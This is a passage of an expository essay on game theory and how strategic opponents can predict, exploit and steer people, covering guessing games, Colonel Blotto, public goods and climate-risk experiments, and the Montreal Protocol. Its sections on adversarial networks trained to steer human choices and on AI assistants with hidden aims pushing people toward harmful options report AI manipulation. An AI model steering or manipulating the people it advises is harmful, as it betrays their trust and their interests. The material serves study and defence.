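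An opponent has a reason to fake a good result on a measure whenever faking is easier than earning it. Additional measures and unannounced checks make faking harder, but not honest work. Choi and colleagues' results suggest that using several measures also makes people less likely to mistake any one of them for the goal. The protection this gives depends on the opponent. A contractor who has to satisfy a count, a spring inspection and a survey of drivers may find it easiest to mend the road, but a rival that can predict every check may still find it easier to cheat.

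## Guessing an opponent's choices, and being steered by one

The contractor who patches potholes profits because he has predicted what the town will count, and the town could have predicted that he would patch them. The outcome of many contests depends on which side better predicts what the other will do next. Economists and psychologists have studied this skill using games simple enough to show each step of the reasoning.

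### Two-thirds of the average

In the guessing game, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. A player with no idea what the others will do might suppose that they choose at random, expect an average of 50, and guess 33. If she thinks the others will reason that far too, she should guess 22. Economists call this level-k reasoning. Each player assumes that the others reason one step less than she does, and a player who takes k steps guesses

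50 × (2/3)^k

or 33, 22, 15 and 10 for one to four steps. The guesses shrink towards 0, the only number that equals two-thirds of itself. If everyone guesses 0, nobody can gain by changing their own guess, which makes it what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

Few people guess 0 the first time they play, and those who do usually lose. When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran the game with groups of students for a 1995 paper, the average first guess was about 37, and many guesses were near 33 or 22. The target was therefore a little under 25. A student who worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 missed by more than 24, while one who reasoned a single step and guessed 33 missed by only 9. Students did best by thinking only slightly further than the others. Guesses fell when the same groups played again.

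In 2004 Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a more realistic version, in which a player expects to meet a mixture of people who reason less than she does. The share of people who take k steps is

e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. A value of about 1.5 fitted a wide range of games. It implies that 22 per cent of people take no steps, 33 per cent take one, 25 per cent take two, 13 per cent take three and 7 per cent take more. A three-step player in this model guesses about 24, because she allows for everyone who will guess high, and she would have done very well in Nagel's groups.

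A player who stops after one step of reasoning may be able to go further but doubt that the others will. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, recount an experiment in which people guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates. Such doubts don't matter when there are only two players, because the average lies halfway between their guesses. Two-thirds of it is therefore always closer to the lower guess, and a player who guesses 0 cannot lose. Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play two games of this kind. Six chose 0 in both games and another ten chose it in one, so more than three quarters never chose it.

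### Reasoning back from the end

Games with several stages call for a different kind of reasoning, working backwards from the last move. In the centipede game, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested in 1992, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot or pass. In one version, the first player could take 40 cents and leave the other 10. Each pass doubled the pot and gave the other player the same choice, for up to four moves.

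The player with the last move gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so he should take. The player who moves before him can foresee this and should take first. The same reasoning applies to every earlier move, so the first player should take her 40 cents immediately. Only about 7 per cent of games ended on the first move.

Passing was often sensible, though. When players pass a few times, both end up with more than the equilibrium would give them, and someone who expects her partner to pass has good reason to pass too. Passing is a weakness only against an opponent who knows roughly when people stop passing and always takes one move earlier.

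### Language models at the guessing game

Deep reasoning helps in the guessing game only if the player also has a realistic view of the other players. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models against the recorded guesses of people who had played on an online platform. The models saw the group's average from each earlier round and chose a number. The best two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 4.1, won 17 per cent of their sessions. Claude Opus 5 won 16 per cent, GPT 5.6 Sol 10 per cent and GPT 5.4 8 per cent.

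In a group of six equally good players, each would win about 17 per cent of the time, so these figures are less poor than they look. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the people won, so the results don't show that the models played worse than people. They do suggest that more reasoning can hurt, since GPT 4.1 is an older model that does not reason at length before answering. When the models made only an opening guess, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.6 Sol differed from people by about 35 points on average. We would expect this gap if the models guessed close to 0 and people guessed much as Nagel's students had. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reports the same tendency in earlier comparisons, but draws mostly on their abstracts.

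The same benchmark tested how well models predict individual people, which an opponent must do to exploit them one at a time. When given a person's earlier choices in a game, the best model predicted the next one with an average error of 17.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The leading general-purpose models came closer to the average of a whole population, but they made people look too much alike, with only about half to two-thirds of the real spread in their predictions. A rival with these abilities could predict a crowd of voters more easily than any one of them.

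People have begun to form expectations about how such models play. Barak and Costa-Gomes had their students play a three-player guessing game for £3 against two other students, and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess fell from 29 to 23, and the share of students who guessed 0 rose from 4 to 15 per cent. Of the 11 who guessed 0 against the models, six expected the models to reason their way to 0, and four expected them to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize.

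Both models, early versions from 2023, had chosen 50. The students had expected far more sophisticated play, but this mistake hardly hurt their results, because any guess below 50 wins against two opponents who choose 50. Some of the change may also have come from practice, since everyone played against people first. When Barak and Costa-Gomes excluded the session that began with the three-player game, the difference shrank to about 4 points and could have been due to chance.

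### Rock-paper-scissors

A player can protect herself at rock-paper-scissors without predicting her opponent's moves. If she picks each move at random with equal chances, then on average she will win a third of the rounds, lose a third and draw a third, whatever her opponent does. People find it hard to choose randomly. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, cite studies in which people favoured rock on the first move and tended to repeat a move that had won and drop one that had lost.

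Wang and colleagues compared four language models with existing data from 411 people. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs. Some programs followed a fixed rule nine times in ten, for example playing whatever would have beaten the player's last move. Others looked for patterns in the player's moves and played to beat the predicted next one. Every program was predictable, so a player who worked out its rule could win most rounds.

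Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people. Against the fixed rules, this was mostly because the models found a rule much sooner, and people who kept playing ended up with similar win rates. People did no better than chance against the three most complicated fixed rules, and the three models did no better than chance against the most complicated one. The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on, perhaps because it could not use such a long history.

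To explain the difference, the researchers used an automated search to find short programs that predicted each player's moves. The programs for people and for the better models all learned which replies had worked after each combination of previous moves. But the program for people predicted the opponent's next move from how often the opponent had played rock, paper and scissors overall, while the models' programs also tracked which move tended to follow which. Counting doesn't help predict an opponent who cycles from rock to paper to scissors, because each move comes up a third of the time. These programs describe average behaviour and may not match how any individual thinks. Expert players would probably do better than the average person.

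The most important result here is that people won less than a third of their rounds against the two hardest pattern-seeking programs, so the programs were exploiting people's habits. The three better models won slightly more than a third. Anyone could have avoided the loss by rolling a die to choose their moves, which makes this one of the easiest weaknesses to repair.

A die is less useful when the options differ in value. Suppose a smuggler can bring goods in by a busy port or a quiet beach, and customs can watch only one. Customs should choose unpredictably, but watch the port more often if more goods could pass through it. Someone has to work out the right proportions first, and officers then have to follow the random result even when it feels wrong.

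### Dividing forces between battlefields

People did better in the Colonel Blotto game, in which each player divides troops between several battlefields without knowing how the opponent will divide theirs. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) presented the game as an election. Each player divided 100 campaign trips between nine states. Whoever made more trips to a state won it, and whoever won more states won the match.

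Every fixed plan in this game loses to some other plan. The obvious plan, to visit eight states 11 times each and the ninth 12 times, loses by five states to four to a player who visits five states 20 times each and ignores the rest. That player loses by eight states to one to someone who visits four of those five states 21 times each, the fifth 12 times, and the other four once each. A good plan therefore depends on what other players are likely to do.

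More than 200 people submitted plans for three tournaments, in which every plan played every other. The first included only people's plans, the second added a few by language models, and the third had 207 from each group. People took all the top ten places in every tournament. In the third, nearly half of people's plans concentrated on five states, compared with 19 per cent of the models'. Such plans scored well in all three tournaments, and the best of them still included a few trips to the weaker states. More than a quarter of the models' plans were close to an even split, compared with 7 per cent of people's. The models also relied heavily on a few numbers, and 43 per cent of their allocations ended in 1.

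The paper's title says that humans outperform language models, which is true of the averages. In the third tournament, the average human plan won about 238 of its 413 matches and the average model plan about 175, as calculated from the scores that Dagaev and colleagues published. But the 26 models included some very small ones. Plans by the four best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3, averaged between 268 and 294 wins, well above the human average, although the best human plan won 357. All four date from 2025, and newer models have replaced them. The people were also unusual, since they were volunteers who had heard of the contest largely through the organisers' online channels, and more than half had studied mathematics, computing or natural science.

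People hardly changed their plans between tournaments, even though the third contained as many plans by models as by people. The plan that won the first tournament also won the second and shared third place in the last. Everyone submitted their plans before seeing any results, so they could not learn from them. An opponent who had seen the entries to the first tournament and could compute a plan that beat most of them would still benefit from people changing their plans so little.

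### Training a program to steer people

An opponent that can influence what people experience may be able to create the habits it wants to exploit. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes a program built to do this, which makes it the most direct test of exploitability so far.

The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate people. The network received a person's last choice, the reward it had brought and what was now on the screen, and learned to predict the person's next choice. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues had already used such networks in *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019) to imitate the choices of people with and without depression. The new step was to train a second network, the adversary, against the imitation. The adversary controlled the rewards or what appeared on the screen, and training reinforced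 the choices that led the imitation to behave as the researchers wanted. This took hundreds of thousands of training steps, far more than they could have run with volunteers. They then used the trained adversary with real people.

In one task, 157 people chose repeatedly between two squares, and after each choice saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square, the target. Before each choice it decided which squares would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the whole game. The participants chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had treated the squares alike.

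In simulations, the adversary got round the limit by first rewarding the target until the player preferred it, then assigning rewards to the other square when she was unlikely to choose it, so that she would not see them. If she switched to the other square, it briefly assigned more rewards to the target to bring her back. If a player tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try of the other square, the adversary rewarded the other square just after she had left it.

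This weakness is not peculiar to humans. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard computer method that raises its estimate of an option when that option brings a reward and lowers it when it does not, and the adversary steered it to the target 73 per cent of the time. Anyone who learns from rewards and assumes that nobody is arranging them can be led like this, however well they reason. By the counterfactual test, then, curing people's biases would have protected them very little, though it might have helped a good deal to tell them that someone was choosing the rewards.

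The steering also depended on training the adversary on the kind of player it would face. In simulations, the adversary trained on human choices moved Q-learning only to 55 per cent, and the one trained on Q-learning moved the model imitating humans only to 58 per cent. A rival would therefore need a good record of how people behave in the situation it wants to exploit. The researchers had data from 484 earlier players, and many companies have records of millions of people.

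Another task tested self-control. People saw 350 shapes in quick succession and had to press a key for the common shape, which made up 90 per cent of them, but hold back for the rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and knew nothing about how the person in front of it was doing. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people had become careless, without bunching them so closely that everyone would wake up. The 139 people who faced this order made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order. That is about a quarter more mistakes, but only two more in 350 shapes. (The researchers left out anyone who made 32 or more, so the figures describe fairly attentive people.)

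The last task came closest to a real conflict of interest. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could entrust any part of it to a trustee. The entrusted amount tripled, and the trustee decided how much to send back. The adversary played the trustee and could return nothing, a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of what it had received. One version of the adversary aimed to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously in the early rounds, especially to people who had entrusted little, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from 209 people than a trustee that repaid at random, although the paper shows the size of the gain only on a graph.

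An investor who reasoned backwards from the last round could have expected to get nothing back in round ten and kept her last 20 units. She could also have stopped investing as soon as the repayments fell. If she had never invested, she would have finished with 200 units. The adversary could profit only from trust that it had built through earlier repayments.

A second version of the trustee aimed to make both sides earn the same, and the gap between their earnings was smaller than with random repayment. The same technique can therefore benefit the people it steers, depending on the aim its owner sets.

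### How the steering works

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues used a network small enough to interpret to examine steering in a two-option task and a task of pressing or holding back. They looked for the point at which a person's preference would settle if the same event kept happening. If a person kept choosing one option and getting nothing, her preference under ordinary rewards would settle slightly against that option, at −0.24 on a log-odds scale, or about a 44 per cent chance of choosing it. Under the adversary, it would settle at 1.11, or about 75 per cent. On this account, the adversary changes how people respond to disappointment, so that they stay with an option that has stopped giving rewards.

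About 36 per cent of people resisted the steering, and these had been almost indifferent between the options beforehand. How a person's preferences behaved before the steering predicted fairly well how far it would move her, with a correlation of −0.60. George and colleagues propose that an auditor could use this to protect people, by fitting the small network to an online service's records and raising an alarm when users' preferences drift outside the normal range. But a company could use the same measurement to find the customers who are easiest to steer, and it would have the records before any auditor did.

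### Advice from a manipulative assistant

None of these adversaries could speak, but those in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) could. In this randomised trial, 233 people each discussed decisions with one of three AI assistants. Some decisions were financial, such as what to buy, and others were emotional, such as how to settle a quarrel. One assistant only tried to help. The second secretly tried to push the person towards a harmful option, and the third had the same hidden aim and a set of psychological tactics for achieving it.

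In the financial decisions, 36 per cent of people moved towards the harmful option after talking to the helpful assistant, compared with 62 per cent after talking to the assistant with a hidden aim. In the emotional decisions the figures were 13 and 42 per cent. The list of tactics added nothing, as the assistant that had it moved 60 per cent of people in the financial decisions and 42 per cent in the emotional ones, so giving an aim to a model that can hold a conversation apparently matters more than giving it tactics.

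The increases of 26 and 29 percentage points are larger than the effect of the silent adversary on the choice between squares, but they measure something different, because people were responding to scenarios written by the researchers and would not face the consequences. Someone choosing an imaginary product has little reason to doubt a friendly adviser or look for a second opinion. Even without any manipulation, more than a third moved towards the harmful financial option, so some of them probably had no firm view to begin with.

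### Higher stakes

Dezfouli and colleagues paid their participants 40 cents, plus one cent for each smiling face in the choice between squares and for each unit of money in the game with the trustee. An investor who kept all her money would have earned $2.40. With so little to gain, people may not have bothered to look for a pattern. Larger rewards would make some of them more careful, but effort helps only people who know what to look for. For example, a strong incentive hardly improved students' answers to the department-store problems about accumulation. The people choosing between squares had no reason to suspect an opponent.

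Talking to others can expose steering or strengthen it, depending on whether the opponent treats everyone alike. Two friends who compared notes would soon have become suspicious if the adversary had led half the players to the left square and half to the right, but they would have confirmed each other's mistake if it had led everyone to the left. Repetition can also help either side. People who played rock-paper-scissors for 300 rounds learned to beat the simpler programs, but those rounds also gave the pattern-seeking programs more moves to learn from.

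In the laboratory, the adversary also had to hand out a fixed number of rewards, could not explain or promise anything, and met each person only once. An assistant that someone consults every day has none of these limits, but it does have a reputation to lose, and its advice leaves a record that other people can check.

The financier Bernard Madoff steered people for many years at very high stakes. Like the trustee in the experiment, he built trust by paying reliably. He reported steady profits, and when clients asked for their money, he paid them with what other clients had put in. Many of his investors were wealthy, and some were banks and charities with professional advisers. The people they consulted were often satisfied clients. The analyst Harry Markopolos worked out that the reported profits were impossible and warned the American regulator from 2000 onwards, without success.

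Madoff's fraud ended in December 2008, after the financial crisis led clients to ask for about $7 billion that he did not have. They needed the cash, and few had recognised the fraud. Their freedom to withdraw protected them when their judgement had not, and it would have done so much sooner if more of them had tested it by asking for all their money back.

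## Free riding and failed coordination

People can fail to protect themselves as a group even when each of them reasons well. Any of Madoff's clients, for example, could have paid an accountant to check his figures. The check would have cost far less than the clients together had at stake, but each could hope that somebody else had already paid for one.

People can fail to cooperate in two ways, which need different remedies. In a social dilemma, each person gains by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. In a coordination game, people want to make matching choices but may fail to settle on the best match. Suppose the shopkeepers who planned a joint delivery service need money for a van that will serve every shop in town. They face a social dilemma, because the van will carry each shopkeeper's goods whether or not he pays. Opening late on Thursdays is a coordination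 game, because customers will come only if nearly all the shops are open, so each shopkeeper wants to open only if he expects the others to. Believable promises are enough to get the shops open on Thursdays, but promises to pay for the van work only if the shopkeepers keep them against their own interest.

### The public goods game

Economists study social dilemmas with the public goods game. In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide at the same time how many to put into a shared project. Every player then receives 0.4 tokens for each token that anyone put in. If a player gives g tokens and the whole group, including her, gives G, she ends up with

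20 − g + 0.4G

For each token a player gives, she gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6, but the four players together receive 1.6. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps 20 tokens, and if everybody gives everything, each ends up with 32. A player does best by giving nothing while the other three give everything, which leaves her with 44 tokens and each of them with 24.

Giving usually falls over the course of a public goods experiment. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) reports that in 12 such experiments, players gave on average between 40 and 60 per cent of their tokens at the start, but 73 per cent of the 1,042 players gave nothing in the last round.

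Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, pooled 27 studies with 711 groups to find what affects giving. People gave more when each token given returned more, when they could talk to one another, and when they stayed in the same group. They gave less when some players had more tokens than others, and when they had played before.

Large groups don't always cooperate worse than small ones. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* describes a 1994 study in which groups of 40 and 100 cooperated better than groups of 4 and 10. Each token contributed returned 0.3 tokens to every player, which added up to 12 tokens for a group of 40 but only 1.2 for a group of 4, so the large groups had much more to gain. We would not expect the same result when the benefit to each person shrinks as more people share it.

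### Why giving declines

Players give less as the game goes on, but the economist James Andreoni found in 1988 that they started giving again when it restarted. They would not have done so if they had given less simply because they had learned that keeping their tokens earned them more.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) offer a better explanation in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*. They asked 140 students in Zurich how much they would give for each average amount the others might give. Fifty-five per cent were conditional cooperators, who gave more if others gave more, and 23 per cent were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. The same students also played ten rounds with changing partners and said each time how much they expected the others to give.

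The conditional cooperators typically gave somewhat less than they expected from others, which is enough to make giving collapse. If everyone gives 80 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round, a group that starts at 10 tokens each will give 8 in the second round, 6.4 in the third and about 1.3 in the tenth. The students only partly adjusted their expectations to what they had just seen, which slowed the decline but did not stop it. In Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations, giving fell even without any free riders.

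Removing a group's most selfish members would therefore not be enough to keep the rest cooperating. Since most people respond to what they think others are doing, an opponent who wants to divide a group has a reason to publicise every member who doesn't contribute.

### Punishing free riders and cooperators

Giving stops declining in many groups when members can punish one another. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, players saw how much each of the others gave and could then pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Each penalty point cut the victim's earnings for that round by 10 per cent. The first two points cost the punisher a token each, and further points cost more.

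When groups stayed together, members gave an average of 7.5 tokens without punishment and 17.0 with it. In the last round, the averages were 3.2 and 18.2. Punishment also raised giving from 3.7 to 11.5 tokens among people who met new partners each round. Purely selfish players would never punish in such a group, because they would pay the whole cost and strangers would get the benefit. But many players were angry at free riders and paid to punish them anyway.

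Some people also punish those who cooperate. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the game with and without punishment. In Melbourne, students gave an average of 4.9 tokens without punishment, the least of any city, but 14.1 with it. In Athens, they gave 6.4 without it and 5.7 with it. Allowing punishment made no significant difference to contributions in five of the 16 cities.

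The cities differed mainly in how often players punished someone who had given at least as much as the punisher. Players gave less in cities where this was more common (rank correlation −0.90). Revenge is a likely motive, because although players didn't know who had punished them, a free rider could guess that it was one of the generous players. Players punished cooperators more in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the law was weaker. Students in one city may not be typical of their country, and these correlations do not prove that weak laws cause the behaviour.

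Herrmann and colleagues see this as a reason for modern societies to discourage revenge and leave punishment to the state. Countries have no such authority above them, so a government that punishes another for not contributing to a common defence may provoke it to retaliate rather than contribute.

### Paying to prevent a catastrophe

Every token does some good in the public goods game, but a defence against a catastrophe may be useless until it reaches a certain size, like a sea wall that is lower than the waves. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether people would pay for such a defence. They gave each member of a group of six €40, and each member could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it did not, they lost the rest with a probability they knew in advance.

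| Chance of losing everything | Average left for a player who pays nothing, if the group fails | Left for a player who pays a fair share, if the group succeeds | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

Failure was sensible when the risk was 10 per cent, because paying cost more than it saved. At 90 per cent it was clearly a mistake, yet five of the ten groups failed. Each group had €240, twice what it needed, so all five would have succeeded if everyone had paid a fair share. By the counterfactual test, poor cooperation therefore accounts for all five failures.

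Outside the laboratory, people rarely know how much they must contribute to avert a threat. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how much players knew about the amount required. Each member of a group of ten could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid each member €0.05, and everyone lost €15 if the group bought too few.

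When the players knew that they needed 150 chips, eight out of ten groups bought enough. Another ten groups knew only that a random draw would set the number between 145 and 155. Four of them bought enough to be certain of safety, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of it. When the range was 140 to 160, all ten groups failed.

A little arithmetic explains the sudden collapse. If the range is R chips wide, one more chip within it lowers the chance of disaster by 1/R, which is worth 15/R euros to the person who buys it. The chip costs €1 and pays back €0.05, so she gains by buying it only if

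15/R ≥ 0.95

or R is no more than about 15.8. With a range of 10, the chip is worth €1.50 to her in added safety, and she should buy it if the others are doing their part. With a range of 20 it is worth only €0.75, and she does better to keep her money. But the same chip is worth €7.50 in added safety to the whole group of ten. The extra uncertainty has turned a coordination game into a social dilemma.

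Players also kept their promises less often when the requirement was uncertain. Before buying, they each announced how many chips they intended to contribute. When the requirement was certain, 98 per cent contributed at least as many as they had pledged, but only 18 per cent did when it could be anything from 100 to 200.

A rival could produce the same effect by hiding its strength, so that its opponents do not know how much defence they need. However, the formula suggests that cooperation would survive a range twice as wide if each player stood to lose €30 instead of €15. Countries that expect to lose everything may therefore keep contributing despite great uncertainty, provided each believes its own share could decide the outcome.

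Better information helps less if it comes late. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play in groups of five, with 40 tokens per player. As in Milinski's game, each player could give 0, 2 or 4 tokens in each of ten rounds, and a group that missed its target lost 90 per cent of what its members had kept. All the groups with a known target of 100 reached it, but only 64 per cent of those with a known target of 150 did. When the target was a random number from 100 to 200, 28 per cent of groups gave 150.

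Other groups began with a target between 50 and 150 tokens, and learned halfway through that it was in fact close to 150. They gave much more from then on, but only 28 per cent of groups given a fairly precise warning reached 150, and 36 per cent of those given a very precise one. Five players can give at most 100 tokens in five rounds, so any group that had given less than 50 by the time of the warning could no longer reach 150.

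People also cooperate less when the reward is further away. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* reports an experiment by Milinski's team in which people cooperated less if the reward for reaching a common goal came weeks later, and less still if it went to future generations. This would help a rival whose threat looked distant while people still had time to prepare for it.

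### When nobody gains by holding back

Groups can fail even if no member would gain from letting the others down. The minimum-effort game shows this clearly. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, were the first to test it in the laboratory. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and the lowest choice limits what everyone gets. In the version used by Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, a player earns, in dollars,

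0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest choice in the group) − 0.10 × (own choice)

If everyone chooses 7, each earns $0.90, and nobody can earn more by choosing a different number. If everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.30. A player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 loses $0.30. Computer networks can work like this, because an intruder who gets in through the least careful office may be able to reach all the others.

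Weber combined the results of several experiments with such games. The table gives the results of the fifth round:

| Players in group | Number of groups | Everyone chose 7 | Someone chose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Group size matters because a single doubtful player can spoil the result for everyone. If people can choose only 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile on average when there is at least an even chance that all the others will choose it. A player with one partner needs to think the partner only 50 per cent likely to choose 7, but a player in a group of 15 needs to think each of the other 14 more than 95 per cent likely to do so, since 0.95¹⁴ is just under a half. Choosing 1 in a large group is therefore reasonable for anyone with slight doubts about the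 others. Appealing to the common good would not help, because everyone already wants the best outcome.

Weber found a way to build large groups that coordinate well. He started with two players and gradually added others until there were 12, showing each newcomer the group's record. Several of these groups kept their lowest choice above 1, and some kept it at 7. No group that began with 12 players kept its lowest choice above 1, and neither did any group whose newcomers had not seen the record. Firms and clubs often grow in a similar way, which may be why large organisations coordinate better than large groups of strangers in a laboratory. The method needs time and a record of success, so it would be of little use to people who must work together for the first time in an emergency.

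### Underestimating other people's support

People who would contribute if others did can hold back because they wrongly believe that others won't. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) reported a survey that asked about 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and what share of their compatriots they thought would do so. Sixty-nine per cent said they would, but the average guess was 43 per cent. The average guess was too low in every country.

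Saying yes to such a question doesn't commit anyone to paying, and some of those who said yes probably wouldn't pay. The low guesses may therefore be closer to what people would do than to what they told the survey. But in an earlier experiment with Americans, Andre and three colleagues found that people gave somewhat more to a climate charity after learning how many others supported action. Some of the pessimism was therefore mistaken, and it reduced donations.

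This weakness is easy to correct, because a trustworthy poll can show everyone at once what the others want. A poll would help more in a coordination game than in a social dilemma. The shopkeepers would all open on Thursdays if they learned that the others wanted to, but some would still leave the van to their neighbours.

### Shared resources that lasted

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that free riding is not inevitable. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries without selling them or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 let a villager send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed over the winter. The rule limited grazing, and neighbours could check compliance by counting cows.

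Ostrom found that the lasting arrangements had several features in common. It was clear who could use the resource, the rules suited local conditions, and most users had a say in changing them. The users, or people answerable to them, watched for cheating. Penalties started small and rose for repeat offences, and people could settle disputes easily. The government let the users run their own affairs, and larger systems were made up of smaller ones that each managed a part. Most of these features were missing in the failed communities she studied. In 2010 Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found good support for her list.

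Ostrom's communities had to work out their rules over time. Fishermen at Alanya in Turkey used to fight over the best places to fish. After more than ten years of trial and error, they settled on drawing lots for starting places and moving along by one every day, so that each had a turn at the best ones. Anyone who fished out of turn would run into the man whose place it was.

Ostrom thought that large problems such as climate change also need efforts at many levels, from towns to treaties. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* tested this with student volunteers in a version of Milinski's game, and concluded that this approach works better than global cooperation alone.

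### Talking

Communication is one of the most effective remedies for free riding, and it works much faster than building institutions. In 1992 Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had groups of eight share a resource that they could easily overuse. Groups that could not talk earned about a fifth of the possible profit, while groups that could talk repeatedly earned nearly three quarters, even though no one enforced their promises. In Daniel Balliet's 2010 review of social-dilemma experiments, communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation on average. The effect was more than twice as large when people talked face to face as when they wrote to one another.

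Even very limited messages can help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a game like Milinski's, played in groups of 3, 7 and 11, in which sharing feelings and expectations was enough to overcome inaction. But Barrett and Dannenberg's players exchanged proposals and pledges before buying chips, and all ten groups still failed when the range was 20 chips wide. Talking lets people agree on a plan and judge one another's intentions, but it does less to keep them to the plan once each can gain by breaking it.

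### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of worldwide cooperation against a shared danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985. Every country has since joined the treaty, the world has stopped making nearly all the substances it first covered, and the ozone layer is recovering.

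Some conditions were unusually favourable. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting these gases would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, even if no other country acted. The United States, the largest producer, therefore hardly faced a social dilemma. A few companies made most of the gases, and they were able to develop substitutes.

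The treaty also changed the incentives of countries with less to gain. Members restricted trade with non-members in the gases and in products containing them. Once most large markets had joined, staying out meant losing customers, so countries wanted to join as long as the others did. From 1990 a fund paid poorer countries' extra costs of complying. Barrett and Dannenberg regard the trade restrictions as a good example of the enforcement that climate agreements need when fear of the danger isn't enough.

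Some factories still cheated in secret, but their emissions could be detected in air samples taken far away. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon afterwards.

### Fast and hidden threats

A fast threat would leave no time for much of this. The fishermen of Alanya took more than ten years to work out their rules, and 13 years passed between the first warning about ozone and the treaty. A rival that grows exponentially could catch up in much less time. The fishermen could also fail for a few seasons and try something else, whereas people who lose to such a rival may not get a second attempt.

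Speed matters less if people have made arrangements beforehand. A house fire leaves no time to argue about who should pay for a fire engine, but most towns settled that long ago by paying for one out of taxes. They could do so because fires are common and much alike. A government preparing in the same way for an unfamiliar threat would have to persuade people to pay for a defence they had never needed.

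How much cooperation helps against a hidden threat depends on what people know about it. If they don't know the danger exists, better cooperation will hardly help, because even perfect cooperators don't fund a defence they see no need for. If they know about the danger but not its size, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, cooperation helps much more. When the number of chips needed for safety was somewhere between 140 and 160, a group could have guaranteed its safety if each member had spent €7 on 16 chips. All ten groups had the money and information to do this, but none did, and they lost €15 a head.

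Ostrom's villagers and the ozone scientists could also check whether others were keeping their promises. People contributing to a defence against a rival may have to keep their work secret from it, which makes it harder for their allies to see who is doing too little. They can let in trusted inspectors, as many countries do under arms-control treaties, but they usually need time to agree on whom to trust. Unlike the ozone layer, a rival could also watch the negotiations and offer individual countries private deals.

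## Recognising and resisting a common opponent

A strategic opponent, unlike a flood, reacts when people cooperate against it. It can hide its preparations, reward some people for leaving the others undefended, or make itself so agreeable that nobody wants to resist. A group that would cooperate well against a flood may therefore still lose to such an opponent.

### Clues that only one person has

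In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. One candidate had eight good points, twice as many as either of the others. When every student read everything, 83 per cent of groups chose him. In other groups, each student read all four of his bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each student. The members of each of these groups together still had all the facts, but fewer than one in four groups chose him. Psychologists call such a problem a hidden profile, because people can identify the best choice only by combining what each of them knows.

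Discussion favours facts that many people know. If each person mentions any given fact she knows with probability p, the chance that a fact known to n people comes up is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

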